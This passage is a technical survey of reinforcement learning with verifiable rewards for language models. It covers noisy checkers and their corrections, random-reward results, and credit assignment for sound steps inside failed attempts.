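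Neither correction can fix the checker that rejects decimals if the correction uses one pair of error rates for all answers. Both corrections then give every accepted answer the same reward and every rejected answer a lower one, so the answer that the checker accepts more often still earns more reward on average. Separate rates for decimals would give c = 1 − 0.95 − 0.10 = −0.05, but both papers require c to be positive. Dividing by −0.05 would in principle reverse the preference, with a reward of −18 for an accepted decimal and +2 for a rejected one, but a small error in the estimated rates would make these rewards badly wrong.

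GRPO's normalization cancels the simple version of the backward correction. Suppose a checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 to a group of four answers, and the correction changes them to 1.5, −0.17, −0.17 and −0.17. Subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling, so the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others, with or without the correction. Both papers point this out. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they also don't subtract the group mean.

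El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a general divisor M, which may vary between questions, and prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the true success rate:

improvement ≥ L − 2 √E[((1 − M)/M)²] × √E[TV²]

Here L is the corrected objective, E is an average over questions, and TV measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For each question, the corrected objective equals the true improvement divided by M, so the two differ by (1 − M)/M times the improvement, and TV limits how large the improvement can be. The second term vanishes when M is 1, which corresponds to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When M is the standard deviation of the true rewards, the bound is the same as for GRPO with a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate this standard deviation using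 the corrected rewards, after subtracting the extra variance that the checker's errors cause. Mistakes in the estimated error rates multiply M by the ratio of the estimated gap to the true one.

In Dr. GRPO, once the group mean is subtracted, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/c, and the published algorithm uses a single c for all questions. At c = 0.6, this makes the reward term 1.67 times as strong. Lowering β would shift the balance between the reward term and the term weighted by β in the same way. The correction therefore does not help distinguish wrongly rejected answers from truly wrong ones.

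### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues tested their method with a real rule-based checker. To estimate its false negative rate during training, they used a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the language model overturns 10 of 40 sampled rejections, the estimate is 100 false negatives among 700 correct answers, or about 14%.

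The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that answers accepted on appeal earned the reward, with no gradient correction. The last column adds the forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
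| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone should have reduced false negatives, but they lowered the average for three of the four models, perhaps because the second model also accepted some wrong answers. In contrast, *TinyV* reports better final performance and faster learning from the same kind of second check. The forward correction also learns from groups in which the checker accepts or rejects every response, which ordinary GRPO ignores, so part of the gain may not come from correcting the checker's errors.

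In another test, Cai and colleagues made the checker's errors depend on the answer's format. The simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, accepted 20% of wrong answers, and always gave the same verdict on the same response. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The fall is hard to explain from average rewards alone, because correct answers in risky formats still earned 0.55 on average, compared with 0.20 for wrong answers. The test did not include a format in which wrong answers score higher than correct ones, so it did not measure whether the corrections would work in that case.

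In experiments with Dr. GRPO and simulated random errors, El Mansouri and colleagues found larger gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Perfect checker | ρ₊ and ρ₋ | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.33 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.33 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.69 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
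| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.69 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

In the third row, the corrected model did better than one trained with a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A simpler explanation is that the default balance between reward and β was too cautious for this model, and the correction happened to strengthen the reward. Sensitivity to noise varied widely between models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.24% to 24.87%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.76% to 52.56%.

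With a real reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K from 52.52% to 59.21%. The other three combinations of model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

In the tests with ordinary GRPO, one condition corrected the rewards but kept the usual division by the standard deviation. By the paper's own argument, this is almost the same algorithm as uncorrected GRPO, yet its accuracy with one reward model was 72.82%, compared with 76.47% for uncorrected GRPO. The drop more likely reflects variation between runs, although El Mansouri and colleagues read it as evidence that the correction needs both parts. If results vary that much between runs, the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same table are not clearly distinguishable from chance.

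### When a reward error helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of a wrong reward depends on which output receives it and how likely the policy is to produce that output, whereas the work above treats all errors as harm to be corrected. The paper compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training, and sorts the proxy's errors into three kinds.

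| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets more than the best output | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad output |
| A bad output that is more likely than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may stall there |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong reward below the policy's initial average | Usually benign: the output attracts no probability |
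| An output that the policy hardly ever produces gets a wrong reward | Benign: the output has little influence on the update |
| A mediocre output that is more likely than the best one gets a low reward | Can be beneficial: the policy does not stall there |

The last case follows from the softmax update, in which an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Take three outputs with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.69. The average reward is −0.44, so the best output has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one has 1.24. Because the mediocre output is 30 times as likely, its logit grows about 26 times as fast. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best output is very rare and has an advantage of only about 0.2. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output has a positive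 advantage, so only its logit grows.

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with these three reward levels. With the true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. When they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The difference in training time was larger when the best output started with a lower probability.

Let π₀ be the starting probability of the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward takes at least a constant multiple of π₀^(−14/13) to come close to the best achievable reward, while training on the proxy takes at most a constant multiple of π₀^(−1). As π₀ shrinks, the difference between the two training times grows without limit, but the ratio between the two bounds grows slowly. Ignoring the constants, the ratio is less than 3 at π₀ = 10⁻⁶.

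The proof assumes a policy that already strongly favours the mediocre output. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and all bad outputs together with between 4% and 8%, which leaves at least 92% for the mediocre one. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so stalling can also happen when they aren't met.

The analysis also makes the simplifying assumptions of a single prompt, a softmax policy that is linear in fixed features of each output, and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. The theorem further assumes that raising one output's logit leaves the others unchanged, which is unrealistic for a language model. Shang and colleagues examine this last assumption separately. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, stalling gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output. If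 they have similar features, learning the mediocre output need not prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

A reward that is too low is generally benign unless the output is the best one. This exception covers most of the wrong penalties that matter in RLVR. When answers are either right or wrong, every correct answer has the highest possible true reward, so every false negative penalizes a best output. The damage is limited if the checker accepts other correct answers to the same question, as with the model that can write fractions.

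The result for rare outputs does not remove the exception either. It holds only for a limited training time, and it requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Over a long run, the policy needs to find the best output even when it is rare.

Shang and colleagues also tested the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Each prompt included two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response was correct only if it followed both. One reward gave partial credit, with 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

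When the model was already much better at one instruction than at the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. But in some tests with a large difference in difficulty, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work on models that almost never produce a fully correct response. For such models, starting with partial credit and switching later worked better than using an all-or-nothing reward from the beginning.

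**Choosing a reward model.** The same categories suggest a better way to evaluate reward models. The usual measure counts how often a reward model ranks the preferred response first. Shang and colleagues' version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse responses still score below the language model's average. When they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, this version usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

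### Random rewards that raised scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve even when its rewards were unrelated to its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

The policy gradient cannot explain this gain. If every answer has the same chance of a reward, c is 0 and the average update is zero. The gain must come from another part of the training procedure, from what the model could already do, or from the test itself. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025.

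*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did rewards for certain incorrect answers, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model also gained little. The official chat format sharply lowered the base model's scores, so its accuracy before training was probably underestimated. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from adjusting to the test's format.

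*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations:

- GRPO clips updates that would change a token's probability too much. This may amplify habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
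- Strong models may benefit in general. On this view the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. It also disputes contamination, because its training datasets are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. That argument covers only the training problems, so it does not answer the evidence that the model had memorised the test.

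*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model more. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results of the two conditions differed sharply. In another test, two versions of the model received the same responses and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. According to the paper, a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates then happen to reinforce it.

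These results weaken many claims that RLVR tolerates noise. If a model gains 21.4 points from random rewards, a similar gain from a checker that is wrong 40% of the time does not show that the model learned from the checker. A convincing test would include a run with random rewards, a model from another family and problems published after the model was released.

This objection partly applies to Cai and colleagues' experiments, since three of their four models come from the Qwen family and MATH-500 is one of their six benchmarks. It applies less to their comparison of corrected with uncorrected training, because both runs start from the same model. On AIME 2025, however, the full method beat the plain rule-based checker by only 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with Llama-3.2-3B it scored 0.4%, below the checker's 1.0%.

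## Good steps penalised inside failed attempts

Wrong penalties can also occur when the checker's verdict is right. Suppose a language model works through a problem in ten steps. It makes an arithmetic error at step 7, then reasons correctly from the wrong number. The checker rejects the final answer, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same negative advantage, including the tokens in the nine sound steps.

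This follows from the definitions, as Mishra and colleagues prove. If the only reward r arrives at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, the return from every token is r. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which is also the same for every token.

Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks that give rewards along the way, because each action's multiplier then includes rewards from before that action. Those earlier rewards distort the estimate of the action's advantage, but, as in REINFORCE, they only add noise to the update without changing its average.

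### Ten steps, one error

Suppose the model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It then solves the problem in 35% of attempts. When it gets a given step right, at least one of the other nine is wrong 61% of the time, so training penalises a correct step more often than it rewards it.

The table shows what this does to one step with two options, right and wrong. The multiplier is the reward minus the success rate, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last column shows how much each case contributes to the average change in the right option's logit.

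| Case | Share of attempts | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 34.9% | +0.651 | +0.023 |
| Failure, this step right | 55.1% | −0.349 | −0.019 |
| Failure, this step wrong | 10.0% | −0.349 | +0.031 |

The contributions sum to +0.035, so the right option becomes more likely on average. The undeserved penalties in the second row remove about a third of what the other two rows add. As in the Pong example, the errors average out if the model makes enough attempts. The average advantage of a correct step is only +0.039, while individual multipliers vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.49.

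Longer tasks make the noise worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software engineering setup in which agents took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens per attempt. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. The survey estimates that with 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. That figure compares variances, so the typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance, would grow only about tenfold.

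### The cancellation hypothesis

In practice, GRPO works better than one might expect from this arithmetic. Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026). They measured the log-probability of every sampled token before and after single GRPO updates. For nearly half of the tokens, it moved in the opposite direction to the sign of the token's advantage. The proportions of tokens that became more likely and less likely were almost the same in successful and failed responses.

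A token can move the wrong way because all tokens share the same network. Let g be the gradient of a token's log-probability and A its advantage. For a small step size α and a batch of N tokens, the log-probability of token j changes by about

(α/N) Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

where ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is the inner product of two gradients and measures how far an update for token k also moves token j. The sum includes token j itself, but the other tokens can outweigh it.

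Cheng and colleagues approximate this influence using only the network's last layer. It then equals the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities πⱼ and πₖ, the factor is

(1 − πⱼ)(1 − πₖ).

The factor is 0.25 if the model gave both occurrences a probability of 0.5, and 0.0001 if it gave both 0.99. Different tokens usually have little influence on each other, so the strongest links are between repeated tokens that the model was unsure about.

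According to the hypothesis, these links determine the net push on each token. Suppose one of four responses succeeds, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, and that a phrase has the same influence wherever it occurs. A phrase that occurs once in every response gets a total push of about 0. A phrase found only in the successful response gets +1.73, and one that also occurs in a single failure gets +1.15. The model would therefore learn mostly from what distinguishes the successful response, even though no one has scored the individual steps.

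Cancellation protects a sound step only if the step also occurs in a successful response. Suppose the three failures all use an equally valid method that no successful response uses, and then make a mistake. Every step of that method keeps its full penalty. Cancellation also does not reward a sound step that every response shares.

### Tests of the hypothesis

To check the links between tokens, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the loss and repeated the update. Low-confidence occurrences of the same token had been raising the probability of the token under study in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens. This confirms that the tokens influence each other, but it does not test whether opposing effects cancel out.

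Another comparison, between training with and without failed responses, bears more directly on cancellation. Training only on successful responses mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens, which also occur in failures. Including the failures shifted the gains towards tokens that carry the reasoning, such as nouns, verbs and conjunctions. When the failures were left out, it was also much less common for a token's probability to move in the opposite direction to the sign of its advantage.

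Cheng and colleagues then estimated the value of individual tokens by having the model continue many times from just before and just after each one and comparing the success rates. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely were worth more than those it had made less likely. Any working policy gradient method should show some such difference, but here it also appeared among tokens from failed responses, which all had the same negative advantage. The differences are small, however, and the paper plots them in thousandths when it varies the amount of sampling.

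The difference in value grew as the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 8. With a single response, the group has no other responses to offset its update. (Under GRPO's formula, a lone response's reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is 0 and an algorithm needs some other baseline to learn from it.) Training on failures alone has a similar problem, because every update lowers the probability of phrases common to all responses. When nearly all responses succeeded or nearly all failed, the difference in value shrank and sometimes reversed.

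Many training systems split a large batch at random into smaller ones and update the model after each. This can separate attempts whose pushes on a shared phrase would otherwise cancel. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and it lands in the first small batch with one failure, while the other two failures land in the second. A phrase common to all four gets a net push of +1.15 in the first update and −1.15 in the second. The second update starts from a changed model, so it does not exactly undo the first.

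When Cheng and colleagues deliberately put successes and failures into separate small batches, performance dropped substantially. When they instead kept all responses to a prompt together and delayed each update until both outcomes were well represented, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The largest gain is partly due to a baseline that collapsed during training. Balancing the outcomes also means discarding some responses, so each update may need more generated text.

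### When penalties hold back correct answers

Deng, Ren and colleagues had already studied the same links between tokens in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) and reached a less favourable conclusion. They took questions on which a model produced both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed.

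The likelihood of correct responses hardly rose for some questions and fell for others, an effect Deng and colleagues call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and kept only the positive updates, this likelihood rose several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions. For some questions, though, it rose more with the penalties included.

The questions with the smallest gains typically had failed responses that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The failed response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. Most of its tokens, including "odd", "prime" and "intersection", also belonged in a correct solution, and penalising them made the correct solution less likely too. In another example, the answer was right but in the wrong format, so the penalty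 was closer to a checker error.

Cancellation and displacement are largely the same effect, measured in different ways. Cheng and colleagues ask whether the more valuable tokens become more likely, while Deng and colleagues ask whether complete correct responses do. A correct response contains many ordinary phrases. If penalties offset the increase in those phrases' probability, the probability of the whole response rises less, even though the model may have learned the step that matters.

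A smaller gain in probability is therefore weak evidence of harm. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties, probability rose more on many questions, but the model's average benchmark score was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. A fall in probability is more worrying, particularly for a correct solution that the model rarely produces, because the model may not produce it again for a long time.

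### Fewer alternatives to learn from

The penalties also affect which responses the model samples next. Under the softmax update, penalising an unlikely token moves most of its lost probability to the most likely alternative. If the unlikely token belonged to a sound step, the penalty moves the model back to its usual approach.

Peng and colleagues calculate what this does to a group of responses. If K responses reach the same point, the expected number of different next tokens is

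Σᵥ [1 − (1 − pᵥ)ᴷ]

where pᵥ is the probability of token v. With three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, eight responses will try 2.8 of them on average. If the probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they will try only 1.2. The model then rarely sees the alternatives, and groups more often contain only successes or only failures, from which GRPO learns nothing.

In a toy task with six correct sequences of three actions, GRPO ended up producing only one of the six. Adding a general bonus for variety restored all six but reduced accuracy to 48%, because the model also tried actions that didn't lead to a correct sequence. Peng and colleagues' method kept all six with 100% accuracy. GRPO's one sequence was also correct, so losing the other five would matter only if the model later needed one of them.

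Positive updates also contribute to this concentration. The leading token appears most often in successful responses simply because the model samples it most often, so it is also reinforced the most. Removing all penalties would not fix this part of the problem.

### Training on failures or successes alone

If penalties on failed responses hit so many sound steps, one might expect the model to learn better without them. But the average update gives no reason to prefer one kind of response. Let q be the probability that the model solves a given prompt, and let ∇q be the gradient that raises it. With the group mean as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, a large group gives:

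- from the successes: (1 − q)∇q
- from the failures: q∇q

The contributions from successes and failures point in the same direction and add up to the full gradient. In the ten-step example, successes contribute 0.023 and failures 0.012, for a total of 0.035. Failures help on average because the deserved penalties on the wrong option outweigh the undeserved ones on the right option.

The share of the signal that comes from failures rises with the model's success rate, from one-tenth on a prompt it solves 10% of the time to nine-tenths on one it solves 90% of the time. Training on failures alone therefore emphasises problems that the model has nearly mastered.

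*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) argues that training on failures alone can work well. Peng and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: penalising a wrong token shifts its probability to the alternatives, which counteracts the concentration of probability. In their own tests, which followed the same general setup, training on failures only slowed this concentration. The Llama model in those tests trained on grade-school problems and the easiest level of a harder set. Failures carry more of the signal on easy problems, which may partly explain the good results.

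In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that training only on failures improved a 3-billion-parameter model quickly at first and then made it collapse. Their remedy, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), keeps GRPO's group comparison but ignores every response with a below-average reward.

They compared WAPO with three other methods on two mathematics datasets and two sets of questions that require several searches. On OTT-QA, the harder of the two search sets, WAPO beat the next best stable method by 9.9 points with Qwen3-4B and 3.2 points with Gemma3-4B. On mathematics it roughly matched the others. This pattern fits the weights above, since successes provide most of the signal on hard prompts. But the tasks also differ in length and tool use, so difficulty may not be the reason.

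The comparison also used unusually loose limits on how far training could move the model. For GRPO, YSS and colleagues let a token's probability grow tenfold before the limit applied, whereas Cheng and colleagues allowed an increase of 28%. YSS and colleagues report that the loose limit gave GRPO its best results in their setup, but penalties may be more dangerous when training on old responses changes the model a lot.

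**Likely and unlikely tokens.** YSS and colleagues traced the collapse to particular tokens. They call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, and otherwise a valley. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.66, so the first token is a peak and the others are valleys. Training on one group at a time gave four different results:

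| Tokens used for training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Stable, but progress soon stopped |
| Rewarded valleys | Collapse into increasingly random text |
| Penalised peaks | Collapse into increasingly random text |
| Penalised valleys | Early improvement, then repetitive text |

Penalised peaks are common in a nearly correct response, because the model is confident in most of its sound steps. Peng and colleagues improved their results by strengthening penalties on the most likely token. This is compatible with the finding of YSS and colleagues, who used the penalised peaks alone, because Peng and colleagues strengthened penalties only at uncertain points and kept the successful responses in training.

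Which method does better also depends on the score used. After training on other mathematics problems, YSS and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. With one attempt per problem, GRPO solved 45.1% and WAPO 36.4% (38.4% in another table of the paper). With 32 attempts, WAPO solved at least one correctly on 76.7% of problems and GRPO on 70.0%. In this test, dropping the failures made a single answer less reliable without narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

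### What better credit would look like

An exact method would compare the chance of success before and after each step and credit the step with the difference, as RUDDER does with its predictions. In the ten-step example, the model starts with a 34.9% chance. The first right step raises it to 38.7%, and after six right steps it is 65.6%. The error at step 7 reduces it to 0, and nothing afterwards changes it. The credit is +0.039 for step 1, rising to +0.066 for step 6, then −0.656 for step 7 and 0 for the last three. These credits add up to −0.349. Group-relative training without the division by the standard deviation gives that same number to each of the ten steps.

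VinePPO, a method from 2024, estimates such chances by generating several continuations from points within a response. It needs no critic, but generating the extra text takes a lot of compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* lists 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or both reasoning and agents, and 4 concern groups of agents.

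The survey does not rank the methods, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. It also warns that if something outside the text influenced both an action and the result, a record of text and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt. A fair comparison requires restoring the situation before the action and trying an alternative. For an agent, that situation includes the state of its files and web pages, which a program can't always restore.

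### Selective token penalties

Deng and colleagues' remedy for displacement keeps the failed responses but reduces some of their penalties. For each token in a failed response, the method estimates how far a penalty on that token would lower the probability of the correct responses in the group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the penalty by a number below 1. In the prime-number example, this would reduce the penalties on words such as "odd" and "prime".

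In single-update tests, the method set the selected penalties to 0, which raised the probability of correct responses more than ordinary GRPO did. Removing the same number of randomly chosen penalties helped much less. In full training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 36.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with the method, compared with 33.9% with GRPO.

That gain comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Scores on AMC move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that it has 40 questions and that the model answered five more correctly. The other models also improved, with average gains between 0.8 and 1.8 points, but the evidence for any single model is weak.

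The method also needs a correct response in the group for comparison. If the only correct response took a different approach, a sound step in a failed response may look unrelated and keep its penalty.

### Credit for each tool call

For agents, a natural unit of credit is one tool call and its result. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure whether each call makes the known correct answer easier to predict. They give a frozen copy of the starting model everything the agent has seen so far and calculate the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. Let d be this number with its sign reversed, so that a smaller d means an easier prediction. (The method adds a small constant to d for stability.) The credit for call k is

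log(dₖ₋₁ / dₖ)

where dₖ is the value after the call.

Suppose a search reduces d from 2 to 1, which gives it a credit of log 2, or 0.69. The agent then opens a misleading page and d rises to 1.25, so that call gets −0.22. The final answer is wrong, and the response has an advantage of −0.58. If a call's own credit and the response's advantage have equal weight, and each call is credited only for the result that immediately follows it, the call that opened the page ends with −0.80. The search ends with +0.11, so it is no longer penalised even though the attempt failed.

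The credits for successive calls add up to log(d₀/d_T), where T is the last call, so extra calls cannot inflate the total. A search may help only after the agent opens one of its results, so TRACE can also average the credit over the next few calls. For calls near the end, TRACE adds a share of the final outcome.

Without that averaging, the credit is a one-step advantage from a frozen critic, so errors in the critic become errors in the update. If an agent opens a page that supports a false answer and then finds evidence against that answer, the method may penalise opening the page, even though a careful investigator would have done the same. The method also requires the correct answer during training.

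On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, training with TRACE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include what the models learned from the final outcome as well as any effect of the added credit. Tao and colleagues report that the learning curves rose earlier and levelled off sooner with the added credit.

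### Restarting from the error

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), in which the model reads its own failed attempt and identifies the first wrong step. The model then samples a group of continuations from just before that step. The algorithm compares their rewards and updates the model only on the new tokens, so the shared beginning gets neither a reward nor a penalty.

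In the ten-step example, the model would ideally identify step 7 and keep the first six steps. Each continuation then has a 65.6% chance of success instead of 34.9%, and differences between their rewards depend only on the last four steps. However, SRPO also trains on an ordinary GRPO group for every prompt, which still penalises sound steps in that group's failed attempts.

Samanta and colleagues compare this with restarting at a random step. Let p be the share of visited states in which a better action would gain at least a given amount. In their idealised analysis, a method that finds these states perfectly needs p² times as many samples as random restarts. If p is 0.1, it needs a hundredth as many, and the guaranteed improvement per update is about five times as large once the constants in the two bounds are included.

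A real model is less reliable at finding its mistakes. If it places the error too late, the kept beginning still contains the mistake, and the model has to recover from it in the continuations. In the experiments, continuations from sound beginnings reached the right answer nearly twice as often as those from flawed ones. If the model places the error too early, it only repeats some work that was already correct.

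SRPO outperformed GRPO on a set of ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On programming problems, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and random restarts. The comparison with random restarts is more informative, because that method also continues from failed attempts and differs from SRPO mainly in where it restarts.

### Penalties aimed at single actions

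A designer may also want to penalise one identifiable mistake, such as a tool call with a missing argument. If the program subtracts the penalty from the response's total reward, the penalty applies to every token, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify it, as it does with length penalties. Subtracting the penalty from the advantage of only the faulty call's tokens would leave the other tokens' advantages unchanged.

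A larger penalty for failure does not separate good steps from bad ones. If successes earn 1 and failures earn −10 instead of 0, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, every advantage becomes 11 times as large, which has much the same effect as a larger step size. If there is no baseline either, the gradient of each sound step's log-probability in a failed response is multiplied by −10.

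The size of the penalty matters more when the agent can decline the task. If success earns 1, failure earns −10 and declining earns 0, an attempt with a success rate of q is worth q − 10(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 91%. A model that solves 60% of its problems would learn to decline them all. The designer may want that for irreversible actions, but in a mathematics exercise the model would stop learning.

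Penalties for a lack of progress can have the same result. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 for each search that finds nothing new, a typical attempt includes eight such searches, and 30% of attempts succeed and earn 1. The average attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so an agent that gives up immediately does better. Reducing the penalty to 0.03 per search raises the average to 0.06, which makes trying worthwhile. But if only 20% of attempts succeeded, as might happen early in training, the average would be −0.04 and the agent would again learn to give up.
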